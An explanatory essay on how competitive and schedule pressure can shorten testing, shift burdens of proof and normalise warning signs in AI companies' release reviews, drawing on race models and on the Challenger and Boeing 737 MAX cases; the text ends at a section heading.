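# How strategic pressure corrupts AI governance processes: rushed risk assessments, compressed testing and rationalised warning signs

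## How AI companies review a model, and why they may test too little

Companies that build the most capable AI models decide largely for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use internally or sell. They do this through a release review, which consists of the tests, risk assessment and sign-off they require before using or releasing a model. The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must add stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A threshold usually works as a release gate, a point that the model may not pass until the company has met stated conditions.

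The executives who run these reviews also have to compete with rivals and satisfy investors. Strategic pressure is the urgency that leaders pass down because of these demands, or because of governments or a public launch date. Staff experience it as production pressure, the everyday push to meet schedules and targets, which makes safety work look like delay. Companies mostly self-certify, meaning that they judge whether their own products meet the safety standard, so pressure to release a product sooner also rushes the safety review.

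### The steps of a review

A review begins with evaluations, which test what the model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every covered model, with warning levels set in advance. A score above the warning level suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold, and the company can then order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. Staff test a version that almost never refuses requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways round the refusals, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses alert thresholds, which should warn testers that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment.

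A company must first decide whether a model needs a full risk assessment. Google repeats its full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the added capability could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. A company in a hurry to release an update has an incentive to judge it too minor for a full assessment.

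The testers are company employees. At OpenAI, for example, the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to a company statement in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI made the statement while disputing a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risk. In both accounts, the work is now divided among senior staff by subject.

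Outside groups may then test the model. OpenAI commits to independent evaluation of dangerous capabilities only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that it gave the model to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and loss-of-control risks. For a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that tests by METR, an AI safety research organisation, agreed with its own finding of low risk from automated AI research. Outside testers can't start until the company gives them the model, so a late handover leaves them less time.

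In the risk assessment, staff turn test results into a judgment about harm. At OpenAI, two documents go to the Safety Advisory Group. A Capabilities Report gives the test results, and a Safeguards Report describes the ways serious harm could happen, the safeguards meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report covering all the company's public models every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. A significantly more capable new model needs an additional analysis when it is released.

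The assessors then compare the model with the capability thresholds. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Both levels concern harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 uses a much lower threshold for legal purposes, of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

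A test score rarely settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic, for instance, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which it defines partly as a doubling of the rate of progress. Mythos Preview improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic concluded that AI-accelerated research had not caused the gains and that the model stayed below the threshold, though it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model had also reached the top of the scale on many of the objectively scored tests, so assessors had to rely on noisy trend lines and the impressions of colleagues who had used it. Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, but judgments based on such evidence leave a lot of room for wishful thinking.

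Company leaders give the final sign-off. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a person they name makes the go/no-go decision and may do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Company leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the Risk Report is approved by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases, alongside a council of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, the parent company. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called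 the framework's governance section "thin" and too reliant on internal judgment.

These arrangements mostly lack stop authority, the power to halt a test, training run or release without the consent of the people responsible for the schedule. At OpenAI, the board has this power, but the Safety Advisory Group, which sees the evidence first, does not.

Anthropic has gone furthest in writing outside criticism into its rules. Reviewers of a Risk Report must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers. Otherwise a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The board and the trust receive the report after the chief executive has approved it,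 and reviewers receive it within a week of that, so their criticism can arrive after the decision has been made. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

OpenAI sets no minimum testing time and does not say who chooses the launch date. Anthropic fixes the intervals between reports and the reviewers' 30-day period, but sets no minimum time for the tests themselves. By default, the executives who give final approval also choose the launch date. OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that it would need "additional time for safety testing before major launches", but its framework of the following year did not specify how much.

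The last step is the system card, the document a company publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It normally comes out with the model, so it informs the public about the release decision too late to change it. Companies can still be candid in these cards. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic admitted that late in the evaluation it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

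### Where pressure does its damage

The most familiar complaint is that companies allow too little time for testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes race dynamics as pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. Leaders can bring a launch forward, or keep the date and move testers to other work. Either way, reviewers have less evidence, even if everyone involved is honest and careful. But a short test alone proves little about whether a company is cutting back on safety. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether Mythos Preview might damage its internal systems before staff began using it widely, and this was the first time the company had held such a review before internal use.

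Pressure can also change how a company assesses test results, or the standard it applies, so that the same results produce a more convenient verdict. Much depends on the burden of proof, meaning whether someone must show that a product is safe before it proceeds or that it is unsafe before it is stopped. OpenAI reports that it treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. If it had instead waited for positive proof of danger, many of those models would have passed on the same evidence.

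Companies can also change their standards openly. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges it still far from the dangerous level, Google may change the alert threshold. Google also considers rivals' models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, on the reasoning that one more model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already on the market with few safeguards. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, that OpenAI announces it and that OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic argues that one developer stopping alone may not make the world safer, and its board and trust must approve the Risk Report themselves when reasoning about rivals plays a major role. A company under pressure will find such arguments persuasive more often than they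 are correct, although an alert can be set at the wrong level and a rival's release does change what one company's caution can achieve. Standards can also slip without any decision, as people gradually accept a known departure from a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong yet. This is called normalization of deviance, a term that comes from a study of the Challenger launch.

In other cases, the test works and the standard stays in place, but nobody acts on the result. A rationalised warning is a danger sign that someone noticed and then explained away, reclassified or judged not to require action. More testing doesn't fix this problem, because the company already has the information. It is also the hardest problem to detect from outside. Outsiders can identify a short test from its dates and a changed standard from the published versions of a policy, but a rationalised warning may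 be recorded only in internal messages.

A company can test quickly without testing too little. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because it releases models frequently, and it plans periodic deep dives to check those tests. If the automated tests catch the flaws that slower tests caught, the company gets the same evidence sooner. Whether they still do needs to be checked for each generation of models, because a test that every new model passes with full marks no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

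### A worked example of the incentive to test less

A company may test too little even if everyone who works there is competent and honest. The calculation below uses invented figures to show why.

A model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cost the world $4 billion, so releasing it untested carries an expected harm of $400 million. Testing for t days misses the flaw, if there is one, with probability e^(−t/20). The first days of testing find the most and later days find less and less. The company fixes any flaw it finds. Each day of delay costs $5 million. In millions of dollars, the total cost is

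5t + 400 × e^(−t/20).

Another day of testing is worthwhile as long as it removes more than $5 million of expected harm. Day t removes about $20 million × e^(−t/20). This falls to $5 million when e^(−t/20) is one quarter, at t = 20 × ln 4, or about 28 days.

If the company bears only half the harm, and the rest falls on strangers who cannot recover their losses, it counts $200 million where it should count $400 million and stops testing after 20 × ln 2, or about 14, days. If it also loses another $5 million of business to a rival for each day of delay, the first day of testing costs $10 million and saves the company just under $10 million, so it does not test at all. The table shows the cost to everyone, so it leaves out this extra $5 million a day, which moves from one company to another. The last row assumes that better tools double the speed of testing and that the company counts all the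 harm.

| Situation | Days of testing | Chance of releasing the flaw | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company counts all the harm | 28 | 2.5% | $239 million |
| Company bears half the harm | 14 | 5% | $269 million |
| Half the harm, and a rival doubles the cost of delay | 0 | 10% | $400 million |
| All the harm, tests twice as fast | 21 | 1.25% | $154 million |

The last row shows legitimate speed. The company tests for a week less than in the first row but releases the flaw half as often. Someone who knew only the number of days would think the company was cutting corners.

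*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the conditions under which firms take too little care, and several of them fit AI developers. A firm cannot pay for damage greater than its assets, so in the worst outcomes it bears only part of the harm, like the company in the example that bears half. A race for market share makes delay expensive. Young industries also attract overconfident founders, and overconfidence shortens testing in the same way as limited liability. In the example, leaders who believe the chance of a flaw is 5% will stop testing at 14 days even if they intend to pay for all the harm. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, but these points are standard economics of accidents and do not depend on that remedy.

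The example also assumes that the company fixes every problem it finds. If it fixes only half, each day of testing is worth half as much and the best stopping point drops back to 14 days, so a habit of ignoring warnings also makes testing look like a waste of money. The formula further assumes that testing produces useful results from the first hour, but a laboratory study may produce none for weeks. If the first 20 days produce nothing, a company that counts all the harm tests for 48 days, while one that counts half does not test at all. Finally, the example allows only full release or none. With a limited release, such as the one Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview, a company can earn some revenue and learn about the model while few people have access, so caution costs it less.

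### The race model

In the example, the rival's effect was a given number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives that effect from the competitors' choices. In its model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

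The model reaches equilibrium at the point where no team gains by changing its safety level alone. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). More rivals therefore mean less safety, because each team wins less often and so suffers less often from its own recklessness, while the advantage of getting ahead stays the same. A larger μ leads to more safety, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

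What the teams know makes a further difference. With maximum enmity and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ (delta). To win, the second team must set its safety below s − Δ, so victory is worth at most s − Δ to it. Standing back is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stands back as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without being challenged. With a narrow lead, the leader takes nearly every risk available. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams act safely and weak teams take risks, so a disaster requires a weak winner,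 which can happen only if all the other teams are even weaker.

Summaries of the paper tend to omit the exceptions to its results. Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low, though neither is ever safer than no team knowing any capability, including its own. More teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner among five teams is rarely weak.

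The direction of the race model's main effects seems to hold for AI companies, but the magnitudes are unreliable, and Armstrong and colleagues offered it as a simple model. They listed changes that a fuller version could make: imprecise information about capability, different levels of enmity between different pairs of teams, uncertainty about rivals' safety and about outcomes, and a race that unfolds step by step instead of jumping to equilibrium. The last seems the most important for release reviews, because companies release many AI models, and one that cuts a test for one release can see what happened before it decides about the next. The company might learn caution from this, or it might equally learn that nothing went wrong. The finding about information concerns only capability, so it gives no reason to keep test results or safeguards secret. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that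 secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity.

A current Anthropic policy closely follows the public-information case. The company promises to delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

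## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

Organisations under pressure often don't know how much safety they are giving up, unlike the teams in the race model. NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is a heavily documented example. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold, but Thiokol's managers withdrew that advice the same night.

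The engineers were worried about the seals in the booster joints. Thiokol built each booster in segments, and each joint between segments (a "field joint") had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. The primary O-ring had to seal the joint within a fraction of a second of ignition, and the secondary O-ring was the backup. Rubber stiffens in the cold and fills a gap more slowly.

NASA's version of a release review was the Flight Readiness Review. Contractors certified their parts in writing to project managers at NASA's centres, who reported to the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich. He reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama ran the booster project. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, NASA followed the procedure for Challenger, but the O-ring problem appeared nowhere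 in the several inches of paper it produced.

### How the acceptable damage grew

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol kept the basic design, with thicker shims and larger O-rings.

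By December 1982 Marshall had accepted that the secondary O-ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the seal as "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters waived the requirement less than a week before the next launch. Many managers still assumed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

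The Presidential Commission traced what happened as the damage got worse:

| Flight | What inspectors found | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring | The top-level review for the next flight did not cover it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint | They calculated a worst case of 0.090 inches and noted that an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
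| January 1985, at 53°F | Soot had passed the primary O-rings in two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary O-ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the primary O-ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the secondary was eroded too | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

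The margin that justified flying after February 1984 was about 5%. In April 1985, erosion reached nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, who had both imposed the constraint and waived it, replied that the leak test before the April flight had been too weak to expose a bad seal, and that a stronger test would catch the next one.

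The stronger test did harm of its own by forcing air through the joint at higher pressure, which blew holes in the protective putty and gave hot gas a path to the O-rings. As Marshall raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Thiokol and NASA both knew of the connection and accepted it to be sure that the joints passed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the whole pattern to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to lower the standard for the next flight.

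The warnings also lost detail as they moved up the management chain. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor. The version for the top-level review was a single chart that left out temperature and cited the backup seal as a reason to fly. Moore and Aldrich never learned of the launch constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, later said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff then logged the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake, so the constraint did not come up in Challenger's review.

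### The teleconference of 27 January

The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F, and no shuttle had flown with its O-rings below 53°F. On a call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. A second call, with more than 30 people at three sites, began at 8:45.

Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, went through the evidence. On the 53°F flight, the grease between the O-rings had turned black over a long arc of the joint. In bench tests, Thiokol had squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, longer than a booster's ignition phase of about 0.6 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

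A flight at 75°F weakened this case because it had also let soot past a primary O-ring, though Boisjoly thought the 53°F flight was much worse. NASA asked him to quantify his concern and he couldn't, although he had been trying to get more data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch below 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He also objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. He told the Presidential Commission that the existing rules set a minimum air temperature of 31°F but no minimum for the joints. The forecast temperature was below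 the 31°F limit.

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, had so far backed his engineers. He asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly showed the managers his photographs again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for them on a pad. Both gave up when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said it had to be a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then agreed to recommend a launch. They reasoned that the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far. They also reasoned that the secondary was in position if the primary failed, although NASA had officially stopped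 counting on that backup three years earlier.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation, acknowledging that the cold was a concern but calling the data inconclusive. A NASA manager asked for objections and heard none. Half an hour later Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled at his own level. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

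### Where the burden of proof moved

In a normal readiness review, the contractor had to show that its rocket was ready. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund said of that evening, adding that nobody could prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He realised only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's booster director, who was at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that NASA had found the recommendation unacceptable and wanted more data showing that temperature itself made the problem more serious. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy thought the questions were no harsher than usual.

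All of them may have been telling the truth. Sharp questions directed at only one side of the argument were enough to change the standard of proof without anyone announcing it. The evidence could not show whether the seal would work at 26°F, so the decision depended almost entirely on whether someone had to prove that it would work or that it would fail.

The same thing happened the next morning with Rockwell, the contractor that built the shuttle's orbiter. Rockwell was worried about ice on the launch pad, and one of its vice presidents told NASA that "we cannot prove it is safe", but NASA went ahead with the launch. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and did not blame the ice for the accident, but it wrote that NASA again seemed to want proof that launching was dangerous. This second case makes it hard to attribute the reversal to one bad-tempered phone call.

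### The flights missing from the comparison

When managers discussed temperature that night, they compared only the flights that had come back with damaged O-rings. Those flights had launched at 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The managers left out the undamaged flights, which they needed to see the effect of temperature. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.

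The pattern was a little less clear than this suggests. The Commission's counts cover only field joints, the type that failed on Challenger. When nozzle joints are included, its flight records show heat marks or erosion on half of the warm flights. All four cold flights also came after Marshall had raised the leak-test pressure, and the higher pressure itself caused damage. But the pattern holds among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, where all four cold flights had field-joint damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had done this analysis. With it, they would have expected damage but could not have known whether the joint would fail, because every earlier flight had survived.

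### Mistake or gamble?

In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how she first thought the launch decision was misconduct. She read the Commission's report as describing "amorally calculating managers" who knew the risk, broke NASA's rules and gambled to keep the schedule. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial apparent rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules. She started again, working through a decade of decisions in an archive of more than 122,000 pages, and concluded that the launch was a mistake resulting from a process she called normalization of deviance.

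In *System Effects*, Vaughan gives a three-part explanation for both of NASA's shuttle accidents. First, the danger signs were unclear when they appeared. A damaged flight might be followed by a clean one, the record cold of January 1985 seemed unlikely to return, and erosion became so common that it looked normal. Second, NASA was under production pressure because it needed to keep its schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It halted flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not stop for a slow study of an ambiguous one. The third part is structural secrecy, which means that the way an organisation divides its work hides the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it, even if nobody conceals anything. Each level of the readiness review relied on the analysis of the level below, so the review approved the drift when it might have stopped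 it.

Some evidence supports the harsher view. The Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Six months before the launch, Boisjoly had warned Lund in writing that a joint failure would mean "loss of human life". NASA's rules required project managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's office, but Marshall did not, so the claim that everyone followed the rules is too generous. Vaughan also writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but the chief astronaut, John Young, called it "the secret seal".

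Still, managers who knew they were gambling would have behaved differently. Mulloy and Hardy argued their case in front of more than 30 people and asked for Thiokol's reasoning in writing, and Hardy refused to overrule the contractor. A lost shuttle would also hurt these managers far more than a late one. The gamble makes sense only for someone who already thinks a disaster very unlikely, and that belief is the mistake Vaughan describes. Her account seems right about the years of drift but explains the final evening less well, because the four Thiokol managers had a clear warning from their own specialists and dropped it within half an hour, after an important customer complained.

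### Columbia and the limits of reform

The Commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. NASA set up the office but, according to Vaughan, did not give it that authority, and the safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the activities they checked. NASA went further with other reforms. It began recording every anomaly, let engineers attend all levels of the readiness review and had astronauts sign the final approval. Later budget cuts and political decisions undid some of these changes.

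In 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing another crew of seven. Foam had been coming off for years. A few days after the accident, the program manager held up a piece and said, "We were comfortable with it." The official investigation board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident.

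The board's agreement with Vaughan supports her theory less than it appears to. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that she testified to the board and then joined its staff, and she largely wrote the chapter on the history behind the accident, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). But the facts about who paid the safety staff do not depend on her theory. NASA carried out its paperwork changes more fully than the change that would have taken power from the people running the schedule.

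### Does the pattern fit AI companies?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They look for four mechanisms. The first is production pressure. Second, each release that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. Third, safety researchers' findings may never reach the people who decide on releases. Fourth, self-certification leaves outside oversight weak.

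Their evidence is uneven. The last point is well documented, but they mostly cite theoretical works, including *Racing to the Precipice*, for the claim that the burden of proof has already moved in AI companies as it did at NASA. Such works cannot show what happened in any company's review. There is also evidence against the claim. For example, OpenAI has treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule this out. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", and that the AI field is far more aware of the danger than NASA was. They also note that inspectors could measure the erosion of an O-ring, while it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI model is a warning.

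The choice of cases is a harder problem. Barkett and colleagues rely on Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they picked because investigators had documented them thoroughly, as investigators do after disasters. Studying only disasters repeats the error of comparing only the damaged flights. Suppose that 80 of 100 organisations drift, meaning they tolerate known departures from their standards, and that four of those 80 have a disaster, as does one of the other 20. Drift would then precede four of the five disasters, even though the risk is 5% with or without it. Nobody has the real counts. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found drift in every industry examined, from healthcare to rail. But if drift is that common, finding it in an AI company is weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

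Hindsight also makes the decision harder to judge. Vaughan points out that the shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, and the O-rings stand out now because they failed. A fair judgment has to use only what people knew on the night. The launch was still a bad decision by that test, and would have been even if Challenger had landed safely. Thiokol's managers approved a flight far colder than any before it and relied on a backup seal that NASA had officially stopped counting on, even though the engineers had first asked to wait a few hours. An AI company that made a similar choice would be open to the same criticism, whether or not drift usually ends in disaster.

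Barkett and colleagues conclude from this that a company should need positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, and that the power to halt should lie outside the chain of command of those who want to ship. They also propose coding every published revision of the companies' safety frameworks to tell drift from honest learning. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitive events if they are drifting. The two will often be hard to separate, because a rival's new model brings competition and new knowledge about risk at the same time. This method would work better if companies stated, before testing a model, which result would stop its release, and published their reasons for any later change to that threshold.

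## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2011 to 2019

Boeing employees did much of the government's safety review of the 737 MAX, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch worked for a different organisation from the officials who approved it. The MAX was a new version of a jet first certified in 1967, and it had software called MCAS that Boeing left out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both crashes a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

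*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of Boeing's decisions. Democratic staff wrote it and it is often accusatory, but they worked from about 600,000 pages of records, including Boeing's emails. They relied on the Indonesian final accident report and the Ethiopian interim report for their account of the two crashes.

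### A rival's plane sets the terms

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched the A320neo, an existing jet with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told staff the next month that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737 and that it would probably build a new small plane instead. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for more than a decade, reportedly phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched the MAX, a 737 with new engines. One industry analyst estimated its cost at $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

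Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots, so Boeing aimed to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX after a computer course, with no time in a flight simulator. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing about $390 million.

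A safety review normally determines how much training pilots need, but Boeing decided in advance that 737 MAX pilots would not need a simulator course. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House Committee that this was a "design objective". Any new feature that pilots would have to practise using put a sales promise at risk. In 2013 managers rejected a backup speed indicator that Boeing had already fitted to its 787, because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course, although the FAA was still questioning this and did not give provisional approval until August 2016. In March 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of a simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

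The schedule added to the pressure. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, the head of the MAX program, called the clock an "excitement generator" and said the team had to be thorough as well as punctual. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its retesting of the plane's electronics. The history of MCAS is more damaging to Boeing than this cut, because a test had already exposed the system's danger.

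### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the plane handled in certain conditions, such as when the nose pointed steeply upward and the wings were close to losing lift. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down without a command from the pilots. The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle at which the plane met the air, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilot had brought the nose back up.

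Boeing counted on pilots to deal with such a fault. Federal guidance assumes they will react within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to share those documents.

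In June 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so the staff decided to present it as an addition to an existing system.

In March 2016 Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speeds so that the plane would meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

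After making MCAS more powerful, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed, so its safety assessment covered a weaker version than the one it sold. Teal said he did not know when he approved the redesign that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the program's engineers, although he did not supervise any of them.

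### Boeing employees as the government's reviewers

US regulators have been able to delegate certification work since the 1920s, and a 2005 rule made it easier to delegate the work to whole companies. Boeing has had this authority, called an Organization Designation Authorization, since 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) describes how the arrangement works at Boeing. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. In this role they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing pays them and their company supervisors influence their careers.

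In November 2016, as certification of the MAX neared its end, Boeing reported the results of a survey of these reviewers. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee. Respondents mostly blamed workload and schedule, and more than 80% were confident that they could address concerns about pressure, according to Business Insider. BloombergQuint noted that the survey covered several types of airliner and that Boeing declined to comment on it. People can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it, so the high confidence figure doesn't negate the other two. But the survey measured how reviewers felt, not how often pressure changed a decision.

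The House Committee documented four instances on the MAX in which reviewers failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013 a reviewer agreed to the plan to play down MCAS. At least four reviewers knew about the ten-second test, but there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The Committee conceded that not every instance broke the rules.

### The warnings and the answers

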